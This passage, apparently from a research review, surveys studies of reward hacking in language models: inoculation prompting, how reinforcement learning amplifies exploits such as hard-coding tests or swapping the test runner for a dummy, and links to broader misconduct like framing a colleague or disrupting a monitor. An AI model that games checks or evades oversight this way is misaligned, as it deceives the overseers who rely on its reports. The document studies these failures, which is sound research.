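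Another experiment by Tan and colleagues supports the explanation more directly. They first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Telling the model that it was Alice or Bob worked as an inoculation prompt only after this training. The prompt's wording was the same before and after, so its effect depended on whether it already brought out the trait.

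Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2-7B on solutions that hard-coded the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts also included an instruction to write code that passes only that test, the trained model hard-coded fewer answers and wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems than before training, even though every training example hard-coded its answer. The model could still learn useful things from those examples, such as how to format a program. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, worked much worse.

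Wichers and colleagues also found that the instructions that most strongly brought out a behavior before training tended to suppress it best when used during training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. The Qwen2 model was the exception. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, probably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions. Inoculation still worked, so its effect on this model can't have depended on the prompt already making cheating likely. The model may instead have learned during training to connect the instruction with cheating, and done so more easily because the instruction described it.

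A hint can unintentionally have a similar effect. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes math problems in which the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these problems by reinforcement learning learned to copy the number. When the researchers removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one, the model failed.

The behavior clearly depended on a cue, but this cue was unusual because, unlike a low score, the hint supplied the answer itself. Without it, the model had nothing to copy. The test with a wrong hint is therefore more informative than the test without a hint, because it shows that the model followed the hinted number even when doing so no longer earned a reward.

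### Weaker protection under reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples. *Steering RL Training* also tried inoculation during reinforcement learning, with prompts that told Qwen3-4B to care only about passing the tests, told it to look for loopholes, or explained how this particular loophole worked. Results varied greatly between runs, with some models rarely cheating once the prompt was removed and others having learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that best prevented cheating also harmed the model's programming ability the most.

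One possible reason is that reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. If the exploit is uncommon even under the inoculation prompt, training first has to make it common under that prompt, and some of that increase can carry over to other prompts. But the supervised experiments with Qwen2 show that this doesn't always happen.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, saw similar variation with a related method. They rewarded a model for agreeing with wrong sums and included a label in each prompt saying how easily the grader was swayed. When a new label described a strict grader, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. But three of nine runs failed to learn the distinction, so the average doesn't describe most of the models well.

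Anthropic has had more success with inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which the company reported that inoculation reduced broader misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning. The two results could both be right, because Anthropic was trying to stop cheating from spreading into other bad behavior, whereas *Steering RL Training* measured whether the model still cheated.

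Inoculation has also worked less well on harder targets. Using a dataset of realistic reward hacks, *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* found no prompt that cleanly reduced the misalignment the dataset caused. According to *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, inoculated models rarely correct a user's false claim. Wichers and colleagues had already seen hints that protection wears off with longer training, perhaps because the model's understanding of the prompt changes.

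### Whether any fixed prompt would do

A model can tie what it learns to any feature that all its training examples share. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke argue that this explains part of inoculation's apparent success. They reproduced seven experiments from the two 2025 papers and added prompts unrelated to the trait, such as a fact about the planet Venus. In several of the experiments, training with an irrelevant prompt also weakened traits once the prompt was removed.

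They then replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that no exact phrase appeared in every training example. Wanted traits that the fixed prompt had suppressed often came back, which suggests that the model had tied everything it learned to that phrase. Unwanted traits often came back too. When the training examples showed reward hacking, rewording the prompt removed most of the protection against broader misalignment.

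The size of this effect is uncertain. Irrelevant prompts strengthened the traits instead of weakening them in the Spanish and capitals experiment, and the attempt to reproduce the hard-coding experiment was inconclusive. Each data point came from a single training run. Rewording may also interfere with real inoculation, since the model has to learn that thousands of different prompts mean the same thing. Riché and Warncke think that when the method works well, most of its effect comes from the prompt's content.

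Tests with placebo prompts suggest that the protection depends on the prompt asking for the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues used a placebo that closely resembled an effective prompt but left out the trait, and it gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared three models of 6.9 billion parameters and found that prompts asking for the trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. A strong prompt cut misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present at test time, which is hard to explain if the model had simply tied the behavior to the prompt.

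Riché and Warncke also point out that if a prompt asks for exactly what the examples contain, and the model already complies, the model learns almost nothing from training on them. This keeps both the exploit and everything useful in the examples out of the weights. A test for the exploit alone would count this as a success, so researchers also need to check whether the model learned the skill they wanted.

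### Similar wording that brings the behavior back

If inoculation makes a behavior depend on a cue, anyone who supplies the cue can bring the behavior back. Dubiński and colleagues found that the cue can be much broader than the training prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, mixed with ordinary examples. When asked its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

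Ten models were then trained with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without the prompt, seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1% of answers. With it, the nine models in which inoculation had worked gave the name nearly every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the name back at substantial rates. The models differed a lot, and a request to be funny when roleplaying produced the name in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers, depending on the model. When the models were trained with another inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the name back.

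Training on the model's own answers, as expert iteration and reinforcement learning do, reduced the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then asked it about other things. With the same prompt present, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Prompts with similar or opposite wording had no visible effect on the model trained on its own answers. But the benefit did not appear in every model they tried.

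Including the reasoning behind the wrong answers also seemed to help. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate under the exact prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" gives the behavior an innocent explanation. However, the rate fell to 6.3% even when they used the same reasoning model's answers with the reasoning deleted, so most of the drop must have another cause.

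*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the inoculation prompt, but the model still reacted to ordinary words with a related meaning. Telling it that it was in "sandbox" or "simulation" mode increased misalignment even when the prompt left out the invented word. Coding agents often work in an environment that developers call a sandbox, so such a cue could easily appear by accident.

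*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of prompts that bring out the unwanted behavior. Only examples with that behavior get the inoculation prompt. Clean examples appear under neutral prompts, unrelated statements and prompts that say the opposite, so the model also learns which wording should not bring the behavior out. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) compared this approach with their own variation, which uses a new token that no user can type as the prompt. They first train the token to stand for the unwanted behavior, and they remove it before anyone uses the model.

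The table shows how often three models hard-coded a test on new programming problems. "Asked" means the prompt was the English inoculation instruction or something close to it.

| Training | Qwen, not asked | Qwen, asked | OLMo, not asked | OLMo, asked | Gemma, not asked | Gemma, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% | – | 40% | – | 97% |
| No inoculation | 96% | 96% | 87% | 94% | 99% | 98% |
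| English instruction, plus clean examples | 5% | 76% | 6% | 81% | 5% | 80% |
| Removable token, plus clean examples | 4% | 30% | 6% | 10% | 5% | 74% |

In the third row, Qwen and OLMo closely match the cue-dependent pattern. Training more than doubled how often Qwen cheated when asked and doubled OLMo's rate, but both models rarely cheated when not asked. Gemma already complied almost every time before training, so its figures provide little evidence about what training added. The clean examples probably account for some of the low rates in the "not asked" columns, so inoculation may not be the only cause.

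The removable token lowered the rate at which Qwen hard-coded when asked to about its level before training, and lowered OLMo's rate to well below its level before training. Other typed descriptions of hard-coding still brought the behavior back in Qwen and Gemma. In their main experiments, on harmful advice, Africa and Holmes also put the token back into the finished models, and the unwanted behavior returned. The behavior was still in the weights, although removing the token had taken away one way to trigger it.

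## Which rare exploits training makes common

There are two accounts of what reinforcement learning does to an exploit that a model uses only occasionally. On the inheritance account, training makes the model succeed more often, but exploits remain the same share of its successes. On the amplification account, that share grows, and exploits may eventually replace honest solutions. Experiments support both accounts. Which one holds seems to depend largely on how many tasks the same exploit works on and whether the model has competing honest solutions.

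### Why training might only inherit exploits

The argument for inheritance comes from a version of reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for moving away from its original probabilities. For each task x, it looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward for answer y, and π₀ is the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

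π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so the odds between them stay as they were in the original model.

The next table applies this to two invented tasks. Any success earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.2, which multiplies the probability of each success relative to that of a failure by about 148.

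| Task (all figures invented) | Honest success | Exploit | Failure | Exploits as a share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, before training | 10% | 1% | 89% | 9% |
| Solvable, after training | 86% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| Nearly impossible, before training | 0.01% | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| Nearly impossible, after training | 0.6% | 60% | 40% | 99% |

On the nearly impossible task, inheritance alone raises the exploit from 1% to 60% of attempts, because almost nothing else earns the reward. A rising exploit rate is therefore not enough to show amplification. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues instead measure the hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, on each task and average the results. Pooling successes across tasks would be misleading, because training adds most successes on hard tasks, where exploits already account for a larger share of successes.

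This makes some comparisons hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.4–0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 12–16% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both were built from the same base model, but R1-Zero's training used much more reinforcement learning. Their later training also differs in other ways, and the rates do not show whether exploits replaced honest solutions or occurred where there were none.

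### Wrong programs that stayed about as common

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found a pattern close to inheritance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 basic Python tasks with only about three tests each, so some wrong programs passed. Zhang also trained another copy on the same tasks with about a hundred different tests each. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the original model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones.

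These counts predicted which tasks would reward failing programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Programs that failed the stricter tests made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts early in training and 15.2% late, and their share also did not grow in a run twice as long. On new tasks, the model trained with weak tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind the other model. Untrained models already produced most of the wrong outputs that kept earning reward.

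Zhang used no KL penalty, so the formula does not guarantee this result. It probably occurred because right and wrong programs that both pass earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor either. The result applies to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and to a mild kind of error. About half of the 2,821 failing programs were wrong, while the rest failed because of faulty tests, unclear conventions or time limits. The wrong ones mostly looked like honest attempts with bugs specific to one task, whereas the same rewrite of a test script works on many tasks.

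### How tasks influence one another through shared weights

In practice, training takes many small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and these steps change the odds between accepted answers, even on a single task. If two accepted answers have probabilities π₁ and π₂ and the model's pass rate is V, then log(π₁/π₂) changes at a rate proportional to (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V). The odds therefore shift further toward the more common answer, which works against an exploit as long as honest solutions are more common.

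Shared weights add the influence of other tasks. With rewards of 1 and 0, an answer's advantage is 1 − V if the grader accepts it and −V if the grader rejects it. Suppose a wrong answer h is possible on many tasks but only some graders accept it. Each accepting task pushes h up everywhere, and each rejecting task pushes it down everywhere. The strength of the push from task x′ on h at task x depends on

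w(x′) = K(x, x′) × π(h | x′)

K measures how much an update to h on one task also changes it on the other, and π(h | x′) is how often the model gives that answer on x′. Let W be the sum of these weights over all tasks, and u the share of W that comes from accepting tasks. If every task has the same pass rate, the total push on h is proportional to

W × [u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V] = W × (u − V)

When W is positive, training makes the wrong answer more common if u is greater than V. Here u is the share of the model's weighted uses of that answer that fall on accepting tasks, and V is the model's overall pass rate. To compare h with the correct answer, Li and colleagues subtract another term for the push that training gives the correct answer on its own task.

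Suppose the model gives h equally often on every task, K is the same throughout, and the pass rate is 50%. Training then makes an answer less likely if it passes on 10% of tasks, and more likely if it passes on 80%. Once the model's pass rate exceeds 80%, training makes the second answer less likely too, so an exploit can become more common early in training and rarer later. An answer that passes on every task keeps getting more likely until the model's pass rate reaches 100%.

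The condition also applies to exploits that depend on a cue. If an agent edits the test script only after a low score, it almost never does so on tasks without a low score, so π(h | x′) is tiny there. Training on those tasks barely reduces the exploit's probability, even if their graders would reject it every time.

The condition describes only one part of the interaction between tasks, and Li and colleagues found that the remaining parts were about as large. It correctly predicted whether other tasks would make a wrong answer more or less likely relative to the correct one for 93% of averages across tasks, but only 70% of individual tasks.

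### Sixty-four multiplication questions

Li and colleagues tested the idea on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9, with a network small enough that they could calculate the probability of each of the 100 possible two-digit answers. They first taught it to give the right answer about 44% of the time, with a few wrong answers mixed in. During reinforcement learning, the grader accepted the right answer to each question and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, but kept the total number of grading errors the same.

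Before reinforcement learning, the hack fraction was 0.128. It fell to an average of 0.025 when each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, and rose to 0.160 when all questions accepted the same wrong answer. Accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

The evidence is strong for the fall but weak for the rise from 0.128 to 0.160. The ten runs in which every question accepted the same answer ended with hack fractions from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, slightly below the starting point. The highest run accounts for much of the average. For these main results, the researchers chose the smallest learning rate (the size of the training steps) that earned nearly the best reward. Larger learning rates gave considerably different results.

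| Learning rate | Change in hack fraction, one question per wrong answer | Change, all questions accept the same one | Runs with an increase when all accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 10 of 10 |

At every step size in the table, hacking ended higher when more questions shared the wrong answer, but whether it ended above its starting level depended on the step size. At 0.003, training strongly amplified the most widely accepted answer and suppressed the narrowest one. GRPO gave a similar result, with changes of +0.663 for the most widely accepted answer and −0.103 for the narrowest.

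How often the original model gives the wrong answer on each question also matters. In a control experiment, the starting network gave one wrong answer about equally often on every question, and the questions differed only in whether the grader accepted it. Because the questions shared weights, training suppressed that answer even when the grader accepted it on half of them. In the main experiment, the network's early training had concentrated each wrong answer on the questions where the grader accepted it, so there was less of it to suppress on the others.

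Some grading errors are therefore far more urgent for a developer to fix than others. Li and colleagues compared removing one wrong answer that every question accepted with removing 64 separate errors. Both repairs removed the same number of mistakes from the grader. Removing the shared error left the model with 98.7% accuracy, while removing the separate errors left it with 90.9%. With larger training steps, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

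A strong KL penalty restored inheritance, as the formula predicts. But when each wrong answer worked on only one question, the penalty removed the helpful suppression and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports a similar drawback in a language model that learned to exploit its grader. A stronger KL penalty reduced the hacking but also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model's.

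### Exploits that work across many tasks

Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagree. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment passed on particular tasks, whereas an agent that can edit its test file can use the same trick on every task. They present this as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured u in those language models. The theory also doesn't fit Zhang's result perfectly, because narrow errors should have become rarer but stayed about as common.

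A larger experiment offers more direct support. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models on programming problems. In one version, a program could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that earned full reward without solving the problem were ordinary buggy attempts, and few had clearly hard-coded the expected outputs. Yet hard-coding eventually dominated. We would expect this if a bug helps on one problem while every problem reinforces hard-coding, but Deng and colleagues did not test that explanation separately.

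In EleutherAI's environment, by contrast, Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The environment had 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty grader, and an exploit that works with only one grader in 26 should spread slowly. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen models are also less likely to carry hacking from one problem to another. After fine-tuning on some exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used other kinds about 25% of the time without being asked, compared with less than 5% for Qwen 3 32B. K in the formula may therefore differ a lot between models.

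### How rare an exploit can be

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect tested how rare a behavior can be and still spread. The company asked a small Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word in each experiment.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Training steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
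| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" and that rare hacks only take longer to become common. The data support this for behaviors that occur about once in several hundred attempts, but not for much rarer ones. Each step used 128 samples, so a word with a rate of 0.16% would initially appear in about one step in five. At a rate of one in a million, 100 steps would probably produce no examples, so training would have nothing to reinforce. The starting rates are also rough. They are all multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

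In this experiment, stories with the word scored higher than equally good stories without it, so even the KL formula predicts that the word will spread. The experiment therefore doesn't test inheritance, but it does show how competition from the intended task can slow a hack. In another version, the model had to follow detailed writing rules and also got a hidden reward for the word "silver". When the model could gradually get better at following the rules, it took 58 or 77 steps for half of its responses to contain the word. It took only 38 steps when the rules were nearly impossible to satisfy, and about 50 when they were too easy to leave room for improvement. These differences appear to come from single runs, so they are suggestive at best.

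A behavior's starting rate also predicts its spread less well in more realistic settings. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach the point where half of its attempts were hacks. Models reached that point sooner when more attempts were sampled per problem, probably because rare hacks turned up earlier. Starting with easy problems and moving to hard ones had the same effect. The researchers suggest that this ordering leaves few honest successes late in training to compete with the hacks the model has already found.

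Deng and colleagues used ten runs of a small model to build a simulator that predicts when hacking will take over in a larger one. Its median error was about 11%, and problem orderings chosen with the simulator's help delayed hacking by an average of 97% compared with four standard orderings. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes another early sign, a rise in a score for what the model had learned about the gap between measured and intended reward. The rise came about 40 steps before hacking became frequent.

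### A few hacks among thousands of honest examples

*Countdown-Code* provides some of the clearest evidence that training can go beyond the behaviors a model inherits. In its task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and return a solution file and a test file. It can solve the puzzle honestly, change the target or the numbers, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. All three earn the same reward, while a hidden check records whether the model solved the original puzzle.

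The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six mostly got better at the puzzles.

They then fine-tuned the models on examples from a stronger model, a common step before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 attempts, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini wrote without being asked to cheat when it could not find a solution. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked, but several picked up the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked in 96.3% of its answers. Smaller models such as Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. The researchers do not know why Llama3.1-8B hacked so little, but they suggest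 that its earlier training may be responsible.

A control run shows that the exploit displaced honest solutions. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct barely hacked during the same reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles. The model could therefore solve most puzzles honestly, but it stopped doing so when the examples included a few hacks. Proportional inheritance cannot easily explain this, since a rare hack should have remained a small share of successes on solvable puzzles. Li and colleagues' account does predict that training will amplify a trick that works on every puzzle.

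To test whether the resistant small models had just encountered too few hacks, the researchers fine-tuned three models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three started hacking earlier when the share of hacks was higher. Llama3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every share. The two Qwen models reached roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% of the examples were hacks, but only 19% and 40% when 5% were.

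The researchers attribute the effect to the proportion of hacks, but the experiment cannot separate proportion from number. The total number of examples was fixed, so the number of hacks also rose, from 100 to 200 to 400. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only 19% after fine-tuning on examples that were 95% honest. Perhaps the honest examples made the model good enough at the puzzles for honest solutions to compete with the exploit.

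The two models also used different exploits. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking by itself, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose training data included a few of o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the test instead. The models differ in size as well as training, but o4-mini's examples included rewritten tests, so the larger model probably learned the method from them. If so, reinforcement learning then made that exploit common.

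The exploit could also remain dependent on a cue, even in a model that had seen o4-mini's hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a hack rate of 96.3% after training without any mention of the loophole. But when an inoculation prompt described the loophole during training, the model almost never hacked once the researchers removed that prompt.

### Whether more training corrects the problem

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether an agent stuck on an exploit eventually finds something better. They used text versions of simple grid games that researchers designed in 2017 to study AI safety. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the reward the agent sees, and used a separate hidden score to measure what the designers wanted.

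In the Boat Race game, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns points for crossing arrows along the way. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow instead. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of visible reward but close to zero on the hidden score, where completing laps would have earned almost 50. In the Absent Supervisor game, a shortcut carries a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points of visible reward but only 25 on the hidden score, because it took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

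Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models quickly find a strategy that earns points, and GRPO reinforces it before they have tried the intended one. Scoring individual steps did not help, and neither did a longer record of past moves. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. A small reward for more varied output changed nothing, while a larger one made the model incoherent.

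Exploration may be only part of the problem. A much larger untrained model that did complete laps in Boat Race earned about 24 points of visible reward, hardly more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. Even if the trained models had tried a lap, they would have gained little visible reward by switching. In Absent Supervisor, by contrast, the shortcut earns more visible reward than the safe route when nobody is watching, so further training on that reward should favor the shortcut.

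The study is weaker evidence on inheritance versus amplification. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training produced the gap between visible and hidden reward, because the original models scored near the minimum and showed no comparable gap. But models with low average scores could still have used the exploits occasionally, and the researchers did not measure how often they did. The prompts also never stated the goal of the game, so some of the behavior may reflect confusion about the task. When the researchers told a large untrained model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

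Training worked better in games where the visible reward matched the designers' goal. All four model sizes improved at a game with lava to avoid. In another game, most runs learned to walk into water, because ending the game early lost fewer points than wandering. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the real goal, which earned far more points. This kind of correction requires the agent to try the better strategy and the grader to give that strategy a higher reward. An agent that already gets full marks by rewriting the test script cannot raise its score by solving the problem honestly.

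## How far an acquired behavior spreads and how hard it is to reverse

A coding agent that has learned to rewrite its test script may just repeat that trick. It may also start looking for ways to cheat on unfamiliar tasks, such as editing the file that records the board in a chess game. Or it may behave badly where there is no score to raise, for instance by framing a colleague to gain influence. Evidence of one kind of spread is weak evidence of the others, so researchers have to test for each separately. In experiments so far, models trained on exploits have usually cheated more on similar tasks, but they have done so less consistently on different tasks and have only sometimes become worse behaved in general.

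### Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries

A small case of spread comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate by message and compete for territory. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B to play it. The agent earned 1 point for each supply center (a key territory) it gained and 0.02 points for each message it sent while units were moving. It began sending duplicate messages, 50 of which earned as much as one supply center. Late in training, it also wrote more and more duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no points.

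Yan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking that overflowed into a similar but unrewarded action, but there is a simpler explanation. Their version of GRPO gives every action in a game the same advantage, calculated from the game's total reward. If games with many duplicate messages scored well and also happened to contain duplicate diary entries, training would have reinforced both, much as useless genes spread alongside useful ones in Hinton and Nowlan's model. The agent may also just have become more repetitive. The pattern is interesting, but it comes from a single successful run, and nobody repeated the training without the bonus for messages, so it isn't good evidence of spread.

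### Cheating on unfamiliar tasks

There is better evidence that acquired behaviors spread to tasks outside training. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding environments with loopholes and left the models to find the loopholes themselves. The researchers tried to design one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. GPT-OSS, for example, replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

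The trained models tried to cheat much more often than the untrained ones on several tasks kept out of training, including *ImpossibleBench* and a chess game against a strong program. But they did not look for exploits consistently. In a maze task, the model exploited the reward function the few times it found the file containing it, but it rarely looked for the file. In other tasks, it often stopped after the first exploit it tried. A small penalty on long answers may also have made the models explore less, and nearly all the training tasks involved software, so the result could partly reflect this setup.

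In a later study, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used some of the same environments to test whether training a model to follow good rules beforehand would limit what it learned. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a document of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, and then trained these copies and the original model in environments that rewarded hacking. The original model's hacking rate on impossible programming problems rose from 3% to 38%. The copies trained on the constitution also learned to hack on such problems.

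On short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting certain phrases, those copies still hacked only about half as often as the original model did after the same training. The constitution thus kept some influence on tasks unlike the ones that had rewarded breaking it. Khursheed and colleagues also devoted about a quarter of each training step to questions that rewarded following the constitution, some of them about gaming a metric. This did not reduce hacking in the coding tasks, so a rule that the model followed in conversation had little effect when it was working as an agent.

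Training can tie a behavior narrowly to its cue. In another experiment from the same study, the researchers rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and penalized it for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 steps, it answered 82% of new math-style requests harmfully, up from 8%. The behavior spread somewhat to requests rewritten as code, but barely to requests framed as stories or asked plainly. The two-number example had a similar result when the model was rewarded for the behavior with the cue and penalized for it without the cue.

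### Misconduct that earns no reward

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models trained in its own coding environments learned to reward hack, then went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Outside researchers could not check this result on Anthropic's models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with open models, from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to GPT-OSS 120B.

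The experiments used difficult programming problems with three known loopholes. In one version, the system prompt described the loopholes but told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention loopholes, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and posts that described them. All four models learned to exploit the loopholes when the prompt described them, but only the two Olmo models did when they had only the documents.

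The researchers then tested for misconduct unrelated to programming. In one scenario, the model learns that the company will soon install a system that can detect misaligned behavior, and the model can interfere. In another, it works as a trading assistant and can gain influence if it fabricates a rule violation by a human colleague. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in some of the worst runs.

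| Model and source of knowledge | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting the monitor | Framing the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, two runs | 2.5 and 3.5 | 5.5 and 7.5 | 4.0 and 10.0 | 65.0 and 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, two runs | 2.1 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 9.0 and 15.0 | 25.0 and 15.0 |

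One model framed a colleague in 65% of cases but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of open-ended questions, so it had not become malicious in general. Not all of the misconduct came from hacking. Olmo 7B also drifted toward misconduct in a control run with the loopholes closed, and the documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. The evidence that hacking contributed is stronger for Olmo 32B trained on the documents, whose misalignment score was significantly higher than in its control run.

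By contrast, both models in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* scored about zero on Anthropic's six misconduct tests. Kimi sometimes failed the monitor test, but it had also done so before training. The researchers also tried to provoke misconduct by adding a prompt during training that called reward hacking evil. They reasoned that a model that kept hacking anyway would learn to defy instructions it associated with being good. The models kept hacking, but their behavior on the misconduct tests hardly changed.

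Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a much stronger link between hacking and misalignment. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. In runs where the model learned to hack, its hacking rate reached nearly 100%, and misalignment rose as hacking did. Misalignment did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned to hack. An inoculation prompt that described hacking as acceptable kept misalignment about as low as in models that never hacked.

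Another experiment tested whether a belief trained in beforehand could replace the prompt. After training on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, the model described hacking favorably and defended this view in debates. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, a separation this complete, in either direction, would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

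The documents had already raised scores on the monitor test before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that test. They suspect that the documents strengthened the existing association between hacking and misconduct that they were meant to break. Creating a new association was easier. After training on documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to hack began to reason about ethical questions that way. A model's statements about hacking therefore poorly predict how learning to hack will change it.

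### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how the models learned about the exploits. Documents and prompts that discuss reward hacking may lead a model to treat many separate tricks as a single trait that people associate with bad character. Models that find the tricks themselves may never make this connection. The Olmo results only partly support this idea. The 7-billion-parameter model framed its colleague more often after learning about the exploits from documents than from a prompt, but the larger model did not.

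The variety of exploits may also matter, but the two groups predict opposite effects. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize three exploits, whereas a wider variety would force it to learn a general habit of seeking reward, which would be more likely to spread into misconduct. The RL-only study suggests that variety leads a model to learn a set of specific tricks, while a few tricks that always work encourage it to see itself as a cheater. Neither group varied the number of exploits while keeping everything else the same.

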